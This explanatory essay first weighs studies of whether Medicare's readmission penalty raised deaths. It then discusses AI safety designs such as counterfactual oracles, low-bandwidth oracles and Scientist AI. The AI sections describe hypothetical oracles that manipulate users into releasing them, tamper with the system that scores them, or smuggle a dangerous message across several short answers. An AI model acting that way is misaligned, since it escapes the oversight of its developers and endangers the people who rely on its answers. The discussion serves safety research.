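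Even proof that the 2010 law reduced readmissions would not show that the penalty was responsible. Medicare had begun publishing readmission rates for individual hospitals in 2009, and MedPAC notes that Congress funded programmes to help hospitals prevent readmissions when it created the penalty. Hospitals might have responded to the published rates, the penalty, the programmes, or some combination.

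Ody and Cutler (2019), in *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, call HRRP one of the largest recent experiments in health care payment. But it had no randomly chosen control group, because the law applied to nearly all general hospitals at once. Researchers could have measured the effect directly if CMS had introduced the penalty at randomly selected hospitals a few years before the rest and counted every return to hospital, however it was billed.

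## The dispute over deaths after the readmission penalty

HRRP counts readmissions but not deaths. The invented hospital saves $40,000 in penalties for each returning heart failure patient it doesn't readmit, whether that patient recovers or dies at home. An early death can help the hospital's score, since a patient who dies on day 5 cannot be readmitted on day 20.

Doctors therefore worried that hospitals would refuse beds to patients who needed them. The penalty might also cause deaths by drawing staff away from other work, or by taking money from hospitals already short of it. The incentive to reduce readmissions was up to 10 to 15 times larger than Medicare's separate incentive to reduce deaths, according to *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018). MedPAC has proposed a single programme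 that would balance the two incentives. But the penalty could also save lives, because better care after discharge might prevent both readmissions and deaths.

### A rise in deaths after discharge

Wadhera and colleagues studied 8.3 million hospital stays for heart failure, heart attack and pneumonia between April 2005 and March 2015. They divided this time into four 30-month periods: two before the law, one between the law and the first penalties, and one after penalties began. They weighted the patients so that the mix of recorded illnesses was similar in each period, and measured how many died within 30 days of discharge.

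If *m*₁ to *m*₄ are the death rates in the four periods, the excess after the law is

(*m*₃ − *m*₂) − (*m*₂ − *m*₁).

This is the change after the law minus the change that was already under way. The excess after penalties began is (*m*₄ − *m*₃) − (*m*₂ − *m*₁). In percentage points, the results were:

| Condition | Change before the law | Change after the law | Change after penalties began | Excess after the law | Excess after penalties began |
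|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 | +0.22 | +0.25 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | +0.15 | −0.26 | −0.03 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 | +0.22 | +0.40 |

All the excesses except the last one for heart attack were statistically significant. An excess of 0.25 percentage points means one more death for every 400 patients discharged. Changyu Shen, one of the researchers, said in IDSE's *CMS Incentivizes Bad Health Care* (2018) that if HRRP was the cause, it may have led to 10,000 additional deaths in five years. The researchers did not claim in the study to have established the cause.

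Patients who died without being readmitted accounted for most of the rise. For heart failure, the excess in such deaths after the law was 0.26 points, slightly more than the excess in all deaths. Hospitals that refused beds to dying patients would produce this pattern. A general fall in readmissions would also move some deaths into this category, because some patients die whether or not a hospital readmits them, but it wouldn't raise the total number of deaths.

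### Monthly trends

Three months earlier, Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*, had reached the opposite conclusion from much the same Medicare records. They calculated a risk-adjusted death rate for each month from 2006 to 2014 and fitted a line that could bend at two dates:

death rate = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *t*₁) + *d* × max(0, *t* − *t*₂).

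Here *t* is the month, *t*₁ is April 2010, just after the law passed, and *t*₂ is October 2012, when penalties began. *b* is the slope before the law, and *c* and *d* are the changes in slope. If HRRP gradually increased deaths, at least one of these changes should be positive.

For heart failure, the death rate after discharge rose by 0.004 percentage points a month before the law, 0.010 between the law and the start of the penalties, and 0.006 after that. Neither change in the rate of increase was statistically significant. A more flexible curve showed the rise starting in 2007, while readmissions began to fall only in 2010. Pneumonia deaths had also been rising before the law and did not rise faster after it. Khera and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of harm.

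For heart failure, the monthly data don't rule out Wadhera's result. The monthly increase in the death rate more than doubled after the law, and the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.002 to 0.015 points. If the monthly increase grew by 0.015 points, the average death rate over the next 30 months would be about 0.22 points higher, which is Wadhera's estimate. For pneumonia, the same calculation gives an upper limit of only 0.03 points, so the two studies do conflict.

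### How the baseline affects the answer

Comparing averages over long periods can put a change in the wrong place. Suppose the death rate was 8% until October 2007 and then rose by 0.01 points every month, and the law made no difference:

| Period | Average death rate | Change from the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| April 2005 to September 2007 | 8.00% | |
| October 2007 to March 2010 | 8.15% | +0.15 |
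| April 2010 to September 2012 | 8.45% | +0.30 |
| October 2012 to March 2015 | 8.75% | +0.30 |

Wadhera's method would show an excess of 0.15 points after the law, even though nothing changed in 2010. Khera, Wang and colleagues (2020) criticized the method in *Post-discharge acute care and outcomes following readmission reduction initiatives* for ignoring trends within each period.

The monthly method allows the slope to change but not the level, so it could miss a sudden increase in deaths that then stayed constant. It also fits a straight line to the years before the law, which hides the turn in 2007.

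A third team used a baseline that started in January 2007, which largely avoids the problem of the earlier turn. Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues (2019), in *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older*, extended the trend before the law into the penalty period and compared it with the actual deaths. Adding up the other two teams' estimates gives roughly comparable figures for how far deaths after discharge were above or below the earlier trend, in percentage points:

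| Condition | Wadhera and colleagues | Huckfeldt and colleagues, White patients | Khera and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.47 | +0.67 | +0.19 |
| Heart attack | −0.29 | +0.13 | −0.16 |
| Pneumonia | +0.62 | +0.05 | −0.15 |

All three teams found heart failure deaths above the earlier trend, though Khera's figure could be due to chance. Only Wadhera's team found a substantial rise for pneumonia. The evidence for an unexplained increase is therefore much better for heart failure, but all three teams assumed that the trend over a few years before 2010 would otherwise have continued.

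### Deaths counted from discharge or from admission

Counting deaths only after discharge can make an improvement in hospital care look like harm. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients die in hospital and 76 of the remaining 950 die within 30 days of going home, a rate of 8.0%. If better care keeps ten of the 50 alive long enough to go home, but they die within 30 days of discharge, the rate after discharge rises to 86 out of 960, or 9.0%. The total is 126 deaths in both cases.

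Some deaths may have shifted from the hospital to the period after discharge. In Khera's 2018 study, the share of heart failure patients who died in hospital fell from 4.3% to 3.5% between 2006 and 2014, while deaths after discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2%. The combined rate rose from 12.7% to 13.6%, before adjustment for how ill the patients were. For pneumonia, the fall in hospital deaths and the rise in deaths after discharge cancelled out, and the combined rate stayed at about 13.2%.

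Wadhera and colleagues also counted deaths within 45 days of admission, which includes deaths in hospital. By this measure, the excess for pneumonia after the law was −0.20 points instead of +0.22, and it was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that a long decline in hospital deaths may have hidden additional deaths at home. But their method already subtracts the earlier trend, so the decline could have hidden those deaths only if it had sped up.

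For heart failure, the excess was still significant after the law, at 0.27 points, but fell just short of significance after penalties began, at 0.17 points. In Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?*, Gupta wrote that this measure showed no significant or meaningful change for heart failure. That overlooks the significant result right after the law.

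Khera's monthly figures contain a possible explanation. Heart failure deaths in hospital had been falling by 0.014 points a month, but the decline almost stopped between the law and the first penalties, a statistically significant change. The penalty is an unlikely cause, because the decline resumed at its old rate once hospitals started paying. Khera and colleagues found no significant change in trend when they combined deaths in hospital with deaths after discharge.

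### Were the patients sicker?

Hospital admissions for heart failure fell by 14% per person on Medicare between 2010 and 2016, according to MedPAC. It thinks doctors were treating more of the milder cases without admitting them, which would raise the death rate among patients still admitted. Suppose 8 of every 100 patients admitted for heart failure die within 30 days of discharge, but the 14 mildest cases have only a 2% risk. If doctors stop admitting those 14, the death rate among the other 86 is 9.0%, although nobody's risk has changed. That increase of about one percentage point is several times the excess in dispute.

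Risk adjustment corrects for this if the records show how ill the patients were. In Khera's 2018 study, the unadjusted death rate after discharge for heart failure rose by 1.8 points, but the adjusted monthly changes add up to about 0.7 points. MedPAC found that adjusted rates of death in hospital or afterwards fell for all three conditions from 2010 to 2016. *Temporal Trends in Heart Failure Incidence Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (2020) found that older age and more risk factors explained a rise in deaths soon after a new diagnosis of heart failure.

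Risk adjustment can also hide a real increase in deaths, because the longer claim forms of 2011 lower adjusted death rates as well as adjusted readmission rates. To avoid this, Wadhera's team used the same number of diagnoses throughout. Khera's team used all the recorded diagnoses, but reported in 2020 that limiting the number made little difference.

Some differences between patients don't appear in the records. Chopra and colleagues describe healthier people moving to private plans, which could therefore raise heart failure deaths in traditional Medicare even if care didn't change. For pneumonia, Wadhera and colleagues point out that hospitals increasingly recorded the most severe cases as sepsis or respiratory failure. This left milder cases in the pneumonia group, which could lower deaths in that group.

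### What happened to patients who were not readmitted

If the penalty killed patients in the way doctors feared, some should have died after returning to hospital and not being admitted. Hsuan and colleagues found that readmissions from emergency departments fell, which suggests that hospitals did become more reluctant to admit returning patients. In 2020, Khera and colleagues examined whether returning patients who were not admitted died more often.

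They divided patients discharged between 2008 and 2016 into four groups. For heart failure, the results were:

| Care in the 30 days after discharge | Share who died within those 30 days |
|---|---|
| Readmitted | 13.2% |
| Observation stay but no readmission | 4.5% |
| Emergency visit only | 9.7% |
| None of these | 7.2% |

Patients who had only an observation stay or emergency visit accounted for less than 10% of the deaths, and their death rates didn't start rising faster after the law or the penalties. Their low death rates don't by themselves show that every decision to send a patient home was safe, since doctors would normally send home the patients who seemed least ill. But if those decisions had caused most of the extra deaths, the trend for these patients should have changed.

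The rise in heart failure deaths came from patients who had no hospital care after discharge. Their death rate rose by 0.08 percentage points a year, compared with 0.05 for all heart failure patients. Part of this could be due to a change in who was in the group. When fewer patients go back to hospital, the group includes more people who would once have been readmitted, and they tend to be sicker.

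Many of the patients who died without further hospital care probably expected to die. Among those with heart failure, 45% had left the hospital for a hospice, compared with under 4% of all heart failure patients. But hospice care doesn't seem to explain the whole rise. When Wadhera and colleagues excluded hospice patients, they still found that deaths after discharge had been falling before the law and rose afterwards, for both heart failure and pneumonia. Other patients may have refused further treatment without entering a hospice. Wadhera's team mentions that do-not-resuscitate orders became more common among heart failure patients in a sample of California hospitals.

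A hospital could also have discouraged patients from coming back. Khera and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the law forbids hospitals to refuse emergency care and the penalty doesn't count emergency visits. But billing records can't show whether a patient stayed home by choice, on bad advice, or because nobody noticed the illness was getting worse.

### Did deaths rise where readmissions fell?

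If preventing readmissions caused deaths, we would expect deaths to rise most at the hospitals that reduced readmissions most. Dharmarajan and colleagues (2017), whose study MedPAC discusses, found that hospitals with larger falls in readmissions tended to do slightly better on deaths. For heart failure, the correlation between a hospital's trend in readmissions and its trend in deaths was 0.066, which means that one trend explained less than half of one percent of the variation in the other.

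This is evidence against a strong link between the two, but a well-run hospital may improve on both measures, which could hide harm from the penalty. Wadhera and colleagues also object that comparing hospitals gives little information about the national death rate. In Dharmarajan's data, heart failure readmissions fell nationally while deaths after discharge rose.

Fonarow (2017) used those data to argue against the program. A table in the article shows a projected fall in heart failure deaths from 7.9% to 6.6% if HRRP had never existed. That projection makes the apparent harm much larger, but it is hard to defend because both Wadhera's team and Khera's found that deaths were already rising before the law.

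Huckfeldt and colleagues compared Black and White patients at the same hospitals. They thought the penalty might harm Black patients more, because Black patients were more likely to be treated at penalized hospitals and often had less access to care elsewhere. Heart failure readmissions fell by 1.55 points more among Black patients, but their death rate did not rise more. The death rate was 0.30 points above the projected rate for Black patients and 0.67 points above it for White patients.

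The researchers describe the increase as limited to White patients, but the difference between White and Black patients was not statistically significant. Among Black patients with heart attacks, deaths were 1.52 points below the projection. The results don't suggest that the penalty harmed Black patients more, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

The same study found that heart failure deaths among White patients were 0.71 points above the projection at penalized hospitals and 0.55 points above it at the others. Such a small difference suggests a cause that affected all hospitals, such as sicker patients. Gupta also compared hospitals by their exposure to the penalty, and found fewer heart attack deaths and no meaningful change for the other two conditions. But both comparisons, like those of readmissions, could miss an effect that was the same at every hospital.

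### The researchers' connections to the program

Khera's 2020 study has five authors, four of whom work under contract with CMS to develop and maintain publicly reported measures of hospital performance. All four also worked on the 2018 study. They state that CMS had no part in designing or conducting the 2020 study. MedPAC, which found "no compelling evidence" that the penalty increased deaths, had recommended in 2008 that Medicare pay less to hospitals with high readmission rates.

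On the other side, Wadhera later called for an end to the program in *A Decade of Observing the Hospital Readmission Reductions Program* (Figueroa and Wadhera, 2022). The two teams' numbers for heart failure are closer than their conclusions, and their positions on the program may have influenced how each side described its results.

### Later studies and what would settle the question

Later research has not settled the dispute. Khera and colleagues mention a second study by Wadhera's team, which used monthly data from 2012 to 2015 and found no change in deaths from heart failure or pneumonia. But nearly all of those months came after penalties began, so the study could not measure a change caused by the law in 2010.

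*Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States* (2022), a review, reports that a study by de Lancer Julnes and Choi found higher risk-adjusted heart failure deaths in the penalty period. The study used 124,287 patient records, far fewer than the national studies. *Trends in Mortality After Incident Hospitalization for Heart Failure Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Vohra, Moghtaderi and colleagues, 2024) followed 1.26 million patients after their first hospital stay for heart failure between 2008 and 2018. Deaths in hospital fell substantially, but deaths after discharge hardly fell. These results don't suggest a large increase in deaths among new patients, though other improvements could have hidden a small one.

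The evidence makes a large increase in deaths across all three conditions very unlikely. It also gives little reason to think that many patients died because hospitals sent them home from emergency departments or observation units. Deaths from heart failure could still have risen by one for every few hundred patients. With more than 300,000 Medicare heart failure stays a year, that could mean hundreds of additional deaths.

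Better data would help narrow down the cause of the rise in deaths. Researchers could count deaths among everyone with heart failure, including those never admitted to a hospital, so that a change in admissions would not change the group. Medical charts could show how ill patients were and whether they wanted further treatment. Gupta suggests checking hospitals exempt from the penalty, because a similar rise in deaths there would point to another cause.

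As with readmissions, introducing the penalty at randomly chosen hospitals first would have given the clearest answer. A trial would need about 200,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the death rate from 8.5% to 8.75%. By penalising half of the hospitals first, Medicare could have had enough heart failure patients in about 15 months, or somewhat longer if death rates varied a lot between hospitals.

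## Oracles scored only on answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle is a design for a safer question-answering AI. Its developers hide a small random share of its answers from everyone, much as a trial might exempt randomly chosen hospitals from a penalty. They score only the hidden answers, so a scored answer cannot have changed the outcome it was about.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed the design under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They imagined an oracle of unlimited intelligence that always gives the answer with the highest expected reward. They also assumed that at least one possible answer would lead users to release the oracle, and that release would bring the highest reward, so an ordinary oracle would give that answer. They reasoned that a design that is safe in this case should also be safe for weaker systems.

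### How an erasure works

Developers could remove the danger by switching the oracle off after every answer and never reading any of them, but then it would be useless. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead leave it to chance whether anybody reads an answer:

1. A user asks about a quantity *F* that a program will be able to measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, *o*, without knowing whether anyone will read it.
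3. Usually, the developers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then does the user read the answer.
4. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" occurs and nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

The reward is therefore

*R* = *u* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *u* is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and *S* is the scoring rule. The oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure times its average score when one occurs. It can't affect the probability, so it does best by maximising the average score. And when an erasure occurs, nobody reads *o*, so *o* can't affect *F*:

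E(*F* | *u* = 1, *o*) = E(*F* | *u* = 1).

Proper scoring rules reward honesty when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, so the best answer is

*o* = E(*F* | *u* = 1),

the average value of *F* when nobody reads the answer. An answer that talked users into releasing the oracle would earn nothing, because it works only if somebody reads it, and by then the reward is fixed at zero.

This holds even for a predictor that gives whichever answer it calculates will score best. Saying that a shaky bank was certain to fail would now lower its score, because only answers that nobody reads are scored.

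### Twenty-six invented companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It had to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read the prediction, profits ranged from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If people read it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became

0.7*b* + 0.6*q*,

where *b* is the profit the company would otherwise have made and *q* is the prediction. For a company with a baseline of 6, this gives:

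| Prediction | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (the counterfactual oracle's answer) | 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 6 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 (the self-consistent answer) | 6 | 10.5 |

The network learned only from erased answers, and its error on those fell to zero. When people read a prediction of *b*, the profit is 1.3*b*, so the prediction is too low by 0.3*b*. If each company comes up equally often, the average squared error on the answers people read settles at about 19. More training can't reduce this error, because only the erased answers are scored, and those are already correct.

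An oracle scored on the answers people read could announce 10.5 and be exactly right. It would look more accurate than the counterfactual oracle, but its answer would raise the company's profit by 75%, while the counterfactual oracle's answer raises it by 30%. The counterfactual oracle still influences the outcome, but it gains nothing by choosing an answer for that influence.

The experiment provides little evidence about manipulation by a capable system, because the network could output only a number and the researchers had written the public's reaction themselves.

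### Incentive without ability

Causal influence diagrams show the same idea by drawing an arrow from each thing to the things it affects, with special shapes for the system's decision and its reward. For an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses these diagrams to separate two things. An oracle has an incentive to influence the world if the state of the world affects its reward, and it has the ability if its answer affects the world. Each mode of the counterfactual oracle cuts one of the two arrows:

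| Oracle | Can the answer change the world? | Does the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual, answer read | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual, answer erased | No | Yes |

In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues later gave a formal test for the dangerous combination. That combination can occur only if a causal diagram of the situation has an unbroken path of arrows from the decision through the world to the reward.

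In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Kumar and colleagues drew the oracle with two copies of the world. People read the answer and react in the actual copy, but nobody reads it in the counterfactual copy, which is the only one that affects the reward.

A diagram can mislead if it leaves out an arrow. If the oracle could tamper with the computer that scores it, for example, it would have a path to the reward that the diagram doesn't show. The analysis also applies only to a perfectly rational system that pursues the reward in the diagram, and training may not produce one.

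### Erasures that happen only in a model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a version that never has to hide an answer from its users. Holtman alters the oracle's learned model of the world so that the people in it always see a blank screen. The oracle finds the answer that would best predict the future of this altered world, then displays that answer on the real screen.

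It is hard to learn how people behave when the screen is blank if the real oracle always displays an answer, because its records then contain no blank screens. Holtman regards Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures as a form of exploration that supplies the missing data. The data could also come from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since they learn no more about a bank from a forecast of next week's rain than from a blank screen.

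This substitute is weakest for the questions people care about most, because getting no answer can itself change what they do. Someone who asks about a bank and gets no answer, for example, may withdraw money to be safe. Without real erasures, nobody would find out if the model got this reaction wrong.

### What users can ask, and what it costs

Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles, and acknowledged that users could no longer ask whatever they liked. Before the deadline, Armstrong reminded entrants that every question had to come with an automated way of checking the answer. The quality of the answers people read is limited by how well the unread ones are scored, so if the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs.

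The outcome must also arrive soon enough to be useful for training. Everitt and colleagues give the example of asking how best to keep the climate healthy for 100 years. The answer would take 100 years to score.

Users can get round some of these limits by committing in advance to what they will do after an erasure. Suppose a charity wants to know which research team to fund. It can promise that after an erasure it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare their results. The oracle can then predict which team would most consistently beat the others. An entry by Wei Dai extended this to intellectual work. After an erasure, people would think about a problem and write down their conclusions as usual, so the oracle's best answer would be to predict what they would write.

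If developers erase 1% of answers, they need about 50,000 questions to get 500 scored answers. Erasing a larger share would speed up training but leave more answers unread, and an unread answer might have contained an important warning.

In *problems with counterfactual oracles*, an online discussion, one participant also worried that a training program treating the zero rewards as feedback might learn mostly from cases in which good and bad answers earned the same reward. Another suggested skipping the training step whenever people read the answer, which would avoid this problem.

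Training on old, resolved questions would be easier, and the oracle couldn't influence those outcomes either, but old data go out of date. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains that the oracle keeps learning from current questions. Because the scored questions are chosen at random, they don't differ systematically from the rest. But what happens after the selection can still differ between the two groups, as the 26 companies show.

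### When another oracle answers instead

The proof assumes that after an erasure people go without an answer. If they ask a second oracle, the first one's best answer changes, because it must predict a world in which people have read the second one's forecast.

In the company example, suppose users who get no answer always ask an identical copy of the oracle and read its reply. If both copies announce *q*, the profit after the first erasure is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6*q*. The only correct prediction on that occasion is 10.5, the self-fulfilling answer the design was meant to avoid, and the copies can reach it without intending to.

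Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid users to ask a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased. One laboratory could enforce this rule, but enforcing it across a whole market would be much harder. If two trading firms each erase 1% of their oracles' answers independently, both answers are erased on only one day in 10,000. On nearly all the days that count for training, each oracle would be predicting prices that the other oracle's answer had moved.

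The same problem arises when people split a hard question into easier ones. One contest entry proposed that after an erasure, a person should work out the answer with the oracle's help on smaller questions. Dai worried that the oracle might then answer those to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Rewarding the oracle only when all the smaller answers were erased too would prevent this, but then people would have to do all the work without the oracle's help.

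### Whether training produces such an oracle

The proof shows which answer earns the most reward. In the comments on the contest, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that this doesn't establish how a trained model will behave. Training might still produce a model that manipulates, even if manipulation earns no reward. Ruling that out would require an argument about which models the training process selects.

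An oracle that gives some weight to later scores, or to the scores of its copies, might distort its answers to make the world easier to predict. With an erasure rate of 1%, a distorted answer lowers the oracle's expected score on the current question by only a hundredth as much as it would if every answer counted, and people read the distorted answer 99% of the time. An oracle that pursues only its score on the current question still has no reason to distort anything.

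Dai argued that ordinary gradient descent should discourage a model from giving up accuracy now for accuracy later, since it adjusts the model to do better on the current question. The experiments with random numbers described earlier support his argument, because models trained by gradient descent alone almost never did this. Another commenter replied that models that look further ahead might be simpler, and so easier for training to find.

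An oracle might also attack the system that scores it. Dai at first thought this system would be secure if it only compared two numbers. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that it is still a physical machine, and that relying on its security is much like relying on a box to hold a dangerous AI. Dai came to agree that the problem was harder than it had seemed. Christiano answered that gradient descent doesn't reward attacks on the scorer, so the danger depends on what kind of model training happens to produce.

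Even an honest oracle could be misled about what it is predicting. Its score depends on what the official record will contain, and Dai points out that a hostile government or AI might one day control that record. An oracle that expects this might give answers that serve that government or AI.

Rubi and Johannes conclude that a counterfactual oracle can be much safer than an ordinary one, but only to the extent that it ignores the consequences of its answers. They add that the versions researchers have some idea how to build are less safe than some that nobody knows how to build.

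### A forecast of a world the reader has left

If all of this works, the oracle reports what would happen if nobody read its answer. Heitzig objects that anyone who has just read the answer knows this condition is false. In the startup example, the oracle would answer 40%, which becomes wrong as soon as the founder reads it. Armstrong had conceded in 2019 that the answer is about "another world, that we don't inhabit".

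How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to do. An investor deciding whether to buy shares needs to know what will happen now that the forecast is public, while someone trying to prevent the predicted event needs to know what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. As Holtman points out, people who ask an oracle about future risks want its warnings to prove false. Dai's contest entry "Pre-crime" proposes asking an oracle which crimes would occur if nobody saw its predictions, so that people can stop them. After an erasure, a program compares the predictions with the crimes on record, but nobody is warned about those crimes because the predictions were erased.

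Doctors who treat high-risk patients early to prevent septic shock are in a similar position. A counterfactual oracle comes closer to what they need than a forecast of the actual outcome. But it predicts what happens if the doctors don't see its answer, and they might still notice the danger and treat the patient. To learn the risk without treatment, they would need to ask a different question.

A reader who knows how people react to a prediction can sometimes work out the actual outcome from the baseline. For example, a baseline of 6 and the reaction rule are enough to calculate that the company will make 7.8. In practice, usually nobody knows how people will react. If they react only slightly, the baseline's error is small and may not matter.

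The baseline also has an advantage over the self-consistent answers that Heitzig prefers to work with, because there is always exactly one average outcome when nobody reads the answer. The startup, by contrast, has three self-consistent answers, and the traffic app that diverts drivers above a cut-off has none. Some researchers on the Scientist AI programme have suggested asking only counterfactual questions because the oracle then has nothing to choose between.

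### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the answers to a fixed list, which in the extreme case contains only "yes" and "no". An AI is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release it with a single word. For longer answers, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only answers shorter than that.

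Suppose the question is which company's shares will do best next week. The oracle picks one from the list *L*, people act on the answer, and the reward at the end of the week is

*R* = (|*L*| − *r*)/(|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r* is the chosen company's rank. The best performer earns a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0.

Since people read the answer, it can still make itself true. Suppose share A would rise by 5% and share B by 4% if the oracle gave no answer, and that being named adds three percentage points. If the oracle names A, A rises by 8% and B by 4%. If it names B, B rises by 7% and A by 5%. Either answer earns full marks, so the oracle's choice determines which company does best. If being named added only half a point, B would rise by 4.5% when named, still less than A's 5%, and A would be the only correct answer.

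Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. They recommend asking only questions like this, or questions whose outcome doesn't depend on the answer. But users need some idea of how strongly people will react to the answer to know whether a question qualifies.

The design can handle questions that no program could score. For example, a charity could fund the project the oracle recommends and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better the recommended one seems to judges a year later. Their judgement can be entirely subjective. But this rewards the oracle for picking projects that impress the judges, even if other projects are more valuable.

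Combining short answers can defeat the limit. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe. Five bits can distinguish 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't score the first half until they have read both, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message. The arrangement is safe only if they can check and reward each part before asking for the next. A single oracle rewarded for its results over many questions could also build up a dangerous message piece by piece.

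An oracle limited to a harmless-looking list of options can still give a harmful answer. In one contest entry, the oracle would choose up to seven ingredients from a list of elements and compounds and give a percentage for each. Its users would try to make the material and auction the rights to it, and the oracle's score would rise with the price. Another commenter pointed out that the oracle could easily score well by inventing something obviously very dangerous, because governments would bid against each other to keep it out of their rivals' hands.

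## Designs that take away the predictor's choice of answer

The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Most people want an answer that stays correct after they read it, so other researchers accept that answers will influence events. They worry that a system with several possible answers might choose one for its effects, and try to design systems that have no such choice.

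### Scientist AI

The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to calculate the probability of an answer. If two theories fit the data equally well, but one gives a new drug a 90% chance of working and the other gives it 30%, the system would report 60%. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) says the system would have no drive to run an experiment to find out which theory is right.

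The 2025 proposal had two safeguards against influence. Users could ask what would happen in a simulated world where the system doesn't exist or has no effect on anything. A second copy of the system could also check each answer and withhold it if revealing it would do harm, for instance by swaying an election. The first safeguard has the same drawback as the counterfactual oracle, because its answers describe a world readers don't live in. For the second, the copy has to predict people's reactions to the answer, which the simulated world leaves out.

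Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero would instead ask the system during training, "if you were to output *q*, how likely would the event be?", for many values of *q*. The correct replies trace out the reaction function. The system can't gain by choosing a convenient *q*, because the question supplies it. But people hear at most one answer to a real question, so nobody observes what other answers would have caused. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate replies to such questions is an open problem.

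Fornasiere and colleagues would also change the training data. Ordinary language models learn from text written to persuade or impress people, and may pick up those aims along with the facts. The proposal is therefore to label each claim with its source, so that "the Earth is flat" becomes "this website said in 2025 that the Earth is flat". The system would then learn about the people who write such posts, however many there are, without having to treat the claim itself as true.

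### The 2026 safety case

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned these ideas into a formal argument. It separates the Predictor, a neural network that estimates probabilities, from the Scaffold, the program that decides what to release. Nothing in the Predictor's training may depend on the effects of releasing its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on new outcomes, as well as releasing several versions and keeping the most accurate. Both methods favour exaggerated forecasts in the bank example. Developers may still add later outcomes to the data for a future model.

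The Scaffold looks for an answer that is self-consistent by the Predictor's estimate, such as 0.6 for the bank. If no answer qualifies, the Scaffold can release one that comes close. If several qualify, it chooses among them by written criteria that outsiders can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm.

That last step still involves a choice. A Scaffold that gave the startup founder 0.9 rather than 0.1, because a failed company would harm its employees, would be steering the world towards a preferred outcome. Bengio and Richardson's team accept this. They want to prevent a hidden preference inside the network, whereas an auditor can at least read a rule in the Scaffold's code and object to it.

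The Scaffold also includes a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are their logarithm.) If an answer would raise the chance of a bank run from 10% to 20%, the log-odds would rise by 0.81, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would block it. But small effects can add up. Fifty answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.09 would pass a limit of 0.1, but if their effects accumulated, they would raise a 0.1% risk to about 8%. The safety case therefore needs a separate assumption that the answers released from a perfectly honest Predictor would be safe taken together.

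Its main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would add too much risk despite the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If randomly initialised networks are sorted into groups by how large their errors are, *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous network would be at most one in 10,000.

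The proof is short, and the argument depends on whether *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and Richardson's team argue that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They argue that *C* should also be small because training does not reward causing the harm.

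But mistakes in a neural network are often related. If a single flaw kept the guardrail from detecting slow manipulation, all 10,000 mistakes could follow from it, and the chance of harm would be roughly the chance of that flaw. The theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent, and the paper acknowledges that its estimate of rarity can collapse if dangerous errors lie in directions that barely affect the training score. It also says nobody can directly compute *R* or *C*. Testers could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous networks, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it is small.

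The theorem doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or several Predictors that influence one another. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that would still need independent checks.

### Reporting a range of probabilities

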